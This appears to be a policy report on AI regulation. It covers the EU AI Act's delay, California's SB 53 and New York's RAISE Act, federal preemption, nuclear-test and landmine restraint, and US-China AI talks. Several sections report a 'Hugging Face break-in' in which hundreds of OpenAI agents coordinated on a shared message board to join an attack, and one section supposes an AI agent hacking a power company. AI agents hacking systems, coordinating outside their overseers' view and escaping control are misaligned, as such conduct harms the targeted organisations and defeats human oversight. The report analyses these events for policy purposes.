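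The missing technical standards are the simplest explanation. Without them, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required. The Commission's proposal tied the starting date to the availability of standards, with the two dates as a backstop. A rule that nobody yet knows how to follow is also worth little to its regulator, so V was low regardless of any threats. But missing standards don't explain the whole package, which also eased some duties that didn't depend on them, such as training staff to understand AI.

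European companies had asked for more. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act. The Commission publicly refused within days. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, then called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The day before the proposal, the French and German governments backed a one-year delay.

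There is less direct evidence for American pressure. Vice President Vance had attacked European AI rules in Paris that February, and Eunews (2025) described the Commission's package as one that "already winks at US multinationals". But Lutnick's steel offer came five days after the proposal and concerned other laws. The best evidence against an American explanation is that the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American laboratories, started on schedule, as did the powers to enforce them. The companies' letter had asked to pause those duties too. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have delayed them first.

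Missing standards probably made some delay unavoidable, and European companies and governments gave the Commission the political support for a long one. American pressure made the proposal easier to defend but probably wasn't necessary. These causes overlap, since American companies lobby in Brussels and European exporters fear American tariffs. The EU's supply-chain laws have a similar history. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports that the EU narrowed those laws under pressure from businesses and that the United States still wasn't satisfied.

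### What separates the rules that held

| Rule | Type | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hush-kitted aircraft | Product requirement | EU | Repealed, with airport limits instead |
| Aviation carbon | Charge | EU | Suspended for long-haul flights, kept within Europe |
| Shipping carbon | Charge | IMO members, by vote | Postponed and weakened |
| Minimum tax | Charge | G7, then nearly 150 countries | American groups exempt from part |
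| Canadian digital tax | Charge | Canada | Cancelled |
| French digital tax | Charge | France | Still collected in July 2026 |
| Digital Markets Act | Conduct rules with fines | EU | In force |
| AI Act duties on general-purpose models | Product and process requirements | EU | In force on schedule |

Charges on foreign firms did worse than requirements. Four of the five charges were dropped at least in part, compared with one of the three sets of requirements. Legislators can put a figure on a charge, and it's easy to describe as theft, as Trump did after the Google fine. There were exceptions. The French tax is clearly a charge on American firms, but it survived because France could withstand the threat. The hush-kit rule, a requirement, was dropped because nearly all its costs fell on one country's firms. The AI Act is also weaker evidence that requirements last than it seems, because Washington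 has directed its specific threats mainly at other laws.

These cases give little support to the idea that obscure technical rules escape notice while visible ones provoke a reaction. Few voters could have explained the engine bypass ratio in the hush-kit rule or the collection rules in the minimum tax, yet both measures drew retaliation or the threat of it because specialists in the affected companies understood exactly what they would lose. The sample is biased, however. A technical rule that nobody in Washington noticed would have caused no dispute and wouldn't be in the table, so obscurity may have protected rules that never became cases.

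The number of regulators also matters, though less obviously. Many governments voting on a single text are vulnerable to pressure because each faces the whole penalty but has only a small chance of deciding the result. The shipping vote fits this pattern, and in the tax case a deal among seven governments settled the matter for the rest. A single regulator can be strong or weak, as France and Canada show. Many governments with separate rules should be hardest to move because Washington has to threaten each one. It is trying to do so, and The Korea Times (2026) reported in April that Greer wanted results on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU at the same time. Modified wheat is an extreme example, since the resistance came from many separate buyers and Washington had no single decision to overturn.

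How exposed France and Canada were to US pressure explains the outcomes of their tax disputes better than any feature of the taxes. Exposure explains the European retreats less well, because the EU was large enough to resist over aircraft and did not. In both aviation cases, an international body gave the EU a way to back down without seeming to give in, and the IMO and the OECD have since done the same for other governments. A global AI pact could do this for Brussels if it ever wanted to loosen its duties on frontier models.

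The AI Office's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will test whether Washington treats technical requirements differently from financial charges. So far the companies have only had to answer questions, and Washington has not retaliated. A fine might change that, since Trump responded to Google's fine within a day. The Commission could instead accept binding commitments from the companies, which might also change their conduct sooner than a fine they would spend years appealing.

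## State laws inside the United States

The federal government can override state laws, a power it doesn't have over French law, but it can't threaten California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, with tariffs as it can France. Under the Constitution, acts of Congress and treaties take precedence over any state law that conflicts with them, and Congress can also forbid the states to regulate a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption.

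### What the refusal leaves open

When a president refuses a treaty, federal law does not change, so the states keep whatever powers they had. Joining the treaty could reduce those powers, because the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that a treaty can override state law even on a subject Congress might not otherwise control.

A president acting alone has limited power over the states. President George W. Bush told state courts to follow an international court's ruling, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that he couldn't make it binding on them without Congress. A formal agreement with another government can override state law, as President Clinton's agreement with Germany on Holocaust-era insurance claims did to a stricter California law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). An American agreement with China on AI could therefore weaken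 state AI laws more than the refusal of a global treaty has.

States can't make treaties, but they can work with foreign governments. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014. The Trump administration sued over the link in 2019, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020.

### Cleaner cars for everybody

David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for a pattern in which a large state's strict rule raises the standards of other states and of the products companies sell everywhere. The Brussels Effect applies the same idea to the EU.

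California limited tailpipe emissions before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California ask for a waiver. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may refuse a waiver only on narrow grounds, for example if the state doesn't need the rule to deal with "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's standards.

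Californians buy only about one in nine new cars sold in the United States, so the state's emissions standards had more influence once other states copied them. New York and Massachusetts adopted them in the early 1990s, and other north-eastern states considered doing the same. Carmakers didn't want to build two fleets, so in 1998 they agreed to sell cars close to California's standard nationwide from the 2001 model year, three years before the EPA could have required it.

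The arrangement also survived two presidents who opposed it. The Bush administration refused California a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2008, and the Obama administration granted it a year later. Trump withdrew the waiver in 2019 and Biden restored it in 2022. While the waiver was withdrawn, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions nationwide, on an easier schedule. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into the four companies and dropped it within months.

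On 12 June 2025 Trump signed three resolutions cancelling the waivers for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035 and for two rules on trucks. Congress passed them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent agency rule by simple majority and stops the agency from issuing a similar one later. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, had concluded that the waivers weren't rules covered by the act. California and ten other states sued the same day on similar grounds, but the act restricts judicial review of what Congress does under it, which was a serious obstacle.

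The carmakers' trade association had lobbied for the repeal, and no group of companies repeated the 2019 deal. General Motors took a $1.6 billion charge that October as it cut back its electric car plans, and Ford announced charges of $19.5 billion in December. Congress had also ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars and the fines for missing federal fuel economy targets, so the lost waiver only partly explains the cutbacks.

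The truck makers' conduct is clearer evidence. In 2023 they promised California that they would meet its standards whatever happened to its legal authority. In August 2025 four of them sued to get out of the promise, with the Justice Department on their side, and in October a federal judge stopped California from enforcing it while the case continued. In 2019 a company could expect the next president to restore the waiver. After 2025 that would probably take an act of Congress, so the companies had much less to gain from keeping a voluntary promise.

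### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

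1. publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days;
2. publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
3. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their own internal use of their models;
4. report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

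The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The amended text followed in March 2026 and left out the ban.

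| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

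The EU's AI Act covers many of the same subjects, but it allows far larger fines and lets EU regulators order a model off the market.

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three state laws could become a "de facto" national standard, repeating the California effect. Disclosure spreads easily because a framework published for Californians is available to everyone. But most of the leading laboratories already published such frameworks, so the duty to publish them requires little change.

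SB 53's main addition is to make it illegal for a company to break its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. Companies can also change their frameworks. That same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, and SB 53 did not prevent it. The fines are also small, since $1 million was about 38 minutes of sales at Anthropic's February revenue rate.

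### An escape that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of California's SB 53. About 1,200 OpenAI agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

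Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the agents caused none of these. Another definition, which could arguably apply, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under any of the three states' laws. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public anyway. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

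Defenders of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence for better rules later. Ziosi (2026) takes this view in *Trust but Verify* but says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. By that measure the law's first year went badly, and no fines under it are publicly known.

### Washington's attempts at preemption

Congress has so far declined to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed.

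Trump turned to an executive order in December 2025. Because an order can't cancel a state law by itself, it set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission had already asked whether it could preempt state AI laws under its own powers, and a group of more than 20 attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)). The first court fight was over a Colorado law that dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not frontier models. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department sided with xAI.

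The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sent to Congress in March, says that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. It also opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI. Enacting both recommendations would remove SB 53 and put very little in its place. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, and control over their own purchasing. The framework is a set of recommendations and has no legal force.

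A June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offers states a better trade. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and in return federally licensed private auditors would check the largest laboratories twice a year. It also counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would very probably have included the Hugging Face break-in.

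The federal draft's safety test is much vaguer. Auditors would ask whether a laboratory has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, so a company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of risk. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the plan within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

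### Attorneys general

State attorneys general don't need an AI law to investigate a laboratory. In January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI under existing criminal and civil law to stop creating sexual images of people without their consent. On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Reuters reported that it covered advertising, health data, minors and the company's internal policies (*OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, 2026).

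After the Hugging Face break-in, fifteen states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August. California opened a formal investigation that month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report the break-in, but the two states used older powers to subpoena the company. Republican attorneys general took part as readily as Democrats.

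Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for the most. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and Altman for consumer protection violations, negligence and product liability, among other claims, and sought up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The case went to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026)). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

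*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion uses OpenAI's own support for slowing down against it: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But Altman backed restraint by the whole industry, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to race ahead. A Florida court would also have to justify controlling research done mostly in California for customers all over the world. It could much more easily restrict what OpenAI tells Floridians about safety, or how it treats their children.

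### Could one act of Congress end it?

State law is the only American legislation written for frontier safety. It also covers internal use, where the EU's powers are in doubt, and a laboratory can't avoid it by staying out of a market, because its offices and staff are in the state. But American laboratories face stronger legal constraints from the European Commission, which can withdraw a model, and from the US Commerce Department, which in June took only days to force Anthropic to pull two models. No state has done anything comparable.

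Congress could end state AI laws, though less easily than it ended the car waivers. California's car rules needed a federal waiver, which Congress could cancel by simple majority. SB 53 needs no waiver, so overriding it would take an ordinary bill, which generally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have less reason than Republicans to give Trump the framework he asked for.

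Congress could also replace state rules with stronger federal ones, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft would in some respects. SB 53 partly provides for this, because California may accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. State attorneys general would lose the least authority, because the White House framework would let them keep enforcing general consumer laws, though it would probably not allow Florida's attempt to control how OpenAI develops its models.

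The laboratories have put up with state laws partly because the laws require little of them, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. That may change, because around the start of December California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator proposed a bill that would put "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026)). If it passed with real limits, the companies would have a much stronger reason to ask Congress to preempt state laws, as the carmakers did once California's rules threatened their petrol cars.

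## Informal restraint between rival governments

A California limit on the speed of AI development would not bind Chinese developers, and opponents of American limits on AI almost always mention China. Washington and Beijing could answer that objection by agreeing on joint limits, but Trump rejects global rules on AI, as he did at the UN. Still, rival governments have sometimes held back without a treaty.

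Informal restraint means that each government holds back, or opens a line of communication, without a treaty in force that obliges it to. In a parallel moratorium, each government stops an activity on the understanding that the others will too. Hotlines and incident notices carry warnings and require each side to give up only some secrecy. In a joint statement, leaders announce a view they share. A moratorium requires the most of a government and a joint statement the least. The United States held back for years on both nuclear explosions and landmines outside a treaty.

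### The uninspected moratorium

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. Washington and London stopped testing when the talks opened, and Moscow stopped after two more explosions in early November. The three governments had signed no agreement to stop and could not inspect each other's test sites.

The halt lasted 34 months. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though he promised to announce it first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced it would test again, and it did so two days later. By early November it had set off more than 50 bombs, including the largest in history. A series that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have begun while Soviet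 diplomats were still negotiating. President Kennedy said the following March that he would never again offer "an uninspected moratorium".

The limits of American restraint were also unclear. During the halt, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran experiments that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive, and they didn't regard these as tests. Governments still disagree about what counts as a test.

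### Thirty-four years without an American explosion

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month halt, which President George H. W. Bush accepted reluctantly, and President Clinton extended it. Clinton had warned that he would prepare to resume testing if another country tested, and China tested a weapon in October 1993. He ordered the preparations but still extended the halt.

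In 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate rejected it in 1999, by 51 votes to 48, and it cannot enter into force until the United States, China and several other named states ratify it. Yet every president since has kept the US halt on nuclear testing, including George W. Bush, who opposed the treaty. The halt also continued after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons.

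By the report's measure of depth, though, the United States gave up less by stopping than its rivals did. It had carried out 1,030 of the world's roughly 2,000 tests, and China only 45. It then spent billions of dollars a year on supercomputers, giant lasers and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction, so that its laboratories could certify old warheads without exploding them. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that if the United States resumed full tests, others would follow and get a chance to catch up. A halt therefore protects the leader's advantage, which helps explain why presidents who disliked the treaty kept the halt.

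The other support is detection. The treaty's monitoring network has more than 300 stations that listen for vibrations in the ground, the sea and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. It operates although the treaty isn't in force. For explosions in hard rock, seismologists often use this formula:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A country can cheat by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This technique, called "decoupling", weakens the seismic waves by a factor of up to about 70. For a one-kiloton explosion, the cavity would have to be around 50 metres across.

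| Explosion | Yield the waves suggest | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton in solid rock | 1 kiloton | 4.5 |
| 1 kiloton in a cavity | 0.014 kiloton | 3.1 |
| 10 kilotons in solid rock | 10 kilotons | 5.2 |
| 10 kilotons in a cavity | 0.14 kiloton | 3.8 |

Engineers designed the network to detect events of about magnitude 4 anywhere, and in many regions it detects smaller ones. It would very probably detect either explosion in solid rock, but it could miss the smaller one in a cavity. A state could therefore cheat and learn something about weapons design, though much less than it would from a full test series.

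Remote measurements can also make a compliant rival appear to be cheating. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was still stalled in the Senate under Reagan, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, where the usual formula for magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield). A legal 150-kiloton Soviet test had a magnitude of about 6.1, which an analyst using the Nevada formula would have read as more than 450 kilotons. American analysts corrected for this but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In 1988 each side let the other measure an explosion at its test site, and the Senate approved the treaty two years later.

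### The order to test again

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile flights, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't settle the question. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

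The United States is not publicly known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since then. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. According to Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, the experiment imitated the kind of muffled test that accusers say China conducts in secret. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

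The halt has survived, at least for now, an order that seemed to end it. The administration has also shown that, despite its dislike of international control, it is willing to open its own sites to a rival in order to inspect the rival's.

### Landmines

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. The United States stayed out, mainly because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Its policy has since changed with almost every president.

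| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June and September 2014 | Obama | Ended production and purchase, then use outside Korea |
| January 2020 | Trump | Allowed use anywhere |
| June 2022 | Biden | Restored the limit to Korea and barred most transfers |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Approved two shipments to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | Trump | Removed the geographic limit again |

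The United States announced its 2014 landmine policy on the last day of a Mine Ban Treaty conference in Mozambique, after a review that Just Security called an agonizing five-year wait. In 2020 the White House said the policy's limits could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". In 2022 the Biden administration said it would align its policy outside Korea with the treaty's key provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024).

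US practice on landmines changed far less than its declared policy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) lists one isolated use, in Afghanistan in 2002, no new production, and no transfers until 2024. The treaty's stigma probably helped, but mines that block an advancing army were also of little use to a country fighting insurgents with overwhelming air power. The president who had adopted the stricter policy then broke the restraint on transfers when Ukraine needed to slow Russian attacks. The weapon's rising military value weakened US restraint more than a change of government had four years earlier.

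Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025, published by the Department of War (2025), lets regional commanders authorise mines in major contingencies and preserves existing stocks unless they are faulty or unsafe. The one real limit it keeps is that every activated mine must be built to destroy itself within 30 days. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days, and none is publicly known.

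Reports from Iran may already show the effect. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) cites images from March of American air-dropped anti-vehicle mines near villages. The Ottawa treaty bans only anti-personnel mines. The Gator system that scatters the anti-vehicle mines is designed to drop both types, but the images alone don't establish that it dropped anti-personnel mines in Iran.

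Countries that had accepted the ban on antipersonnel mines as binding law did no better. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland followed in January, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines* (2026). Poland's government explained in its withdrawal notice, circulated by the United Nations (2025), that hostile states "may exploit the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This closely resembles a prisoner's dilemma, since Russia never joined and uses mines heavily. Ukraine declared the treaty suspended, and the other members replied that nobody can suspend it. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 162 members remain and that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty has kept most of its members but lost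 those most exposed to a neighbour outside it.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. CBS News (2026), in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported that they had agreed to create the channel and that, according to the White House, both leaders would use the term "super intelligence". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reported only that they would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", which fits Mills's account better.

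In mid-November, days before the leaders met again, the United States joined eight other governments in a very different arrangement. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the nine would identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. Washington will evidently coordinate on AI to protect its lead, but the accord gives little reason to think it would also coordinate to slow its own companies down.

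At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the third of the year, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI's security risks.

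The most specific claim about the talks came afterwards, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in their written accounts.

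Bessent's version is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's attempt earlier in 2026 to cut Anthropic off from defense contractors after the company refused to drop a limit on lethal autonomous warfare. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding accurately, Washington promised Xi something close to what it had punished Amodei for requesting.

### Why AI restraint is harder to see

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but the main outward sign of training a model is electricity use. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power lines, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Developers can also split a training run between sites. And they find ways to get more from the same chips, so a country could keep to a limit on computing power while its models went on improving.

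Computer simulation made the halt to nuclear testing easier to keep because it let the United States maintain its existing weapons. Substitutes would instead weaken a halt to large training runs, because laboratories would improve their models in other ways. Anthropic raised the same objection to a perplexity cap.

Inspection could solve part of the problem. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's account. If a secret run used a tenth of the chips, inspectors could check just 44 at random and have less than a 1 percent chance of missing it (0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0097). If it used one chip in a hundred, they would need to check 459. But inspectors would first need to know where all the chips are, and the owner would have to let them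 in. Nothing made public from either summit mentions such inspections.

Washington could probably enforce a halt at home, as its June order to Anthropic suggests, but it lacks a way to find out whether China had done the same.

### What a warning is worth without inspection

An incident channel can still help with the narrower problem of an accident that looks like an attack. During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet forces in the area could compare the message with what the aircraft did.

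Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory breaks into a Chinese power company, and Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington ordered it. Washington then says it was an accident. If Washington would always say this, even after a deliberate attack, Beijing should still put the chance of an accident at 70 percent. If Washington would always say it after an accident but only one time in five after a deliberate attack, the chance of an accident rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 92 percent.

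The content of the message determines which of these cases applies. Any government can claim an accident, but one that also sends the agent's network addresses and the means to shut it down has given up the attack, which a real attacker would seldom do. Beijing can test that information on its own systems without inspecting an American laboratory.

The channel can't show that either country has held back from anything, because the only evidence would be the other side's word. Contact may also stop when it is needed most. In August 2022, Beijing suspended several military talks in a dispute over Taiwan. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Senior military contacts resumed only after a summit that November.

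Washington must also learn of an accident before it can warn anyone. California officials concluded that state law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and the federal testing arrangements are voluntary. If a laboratory did not disclose a similar escape, American officials would be unable to send a warning until the victim contacted them.
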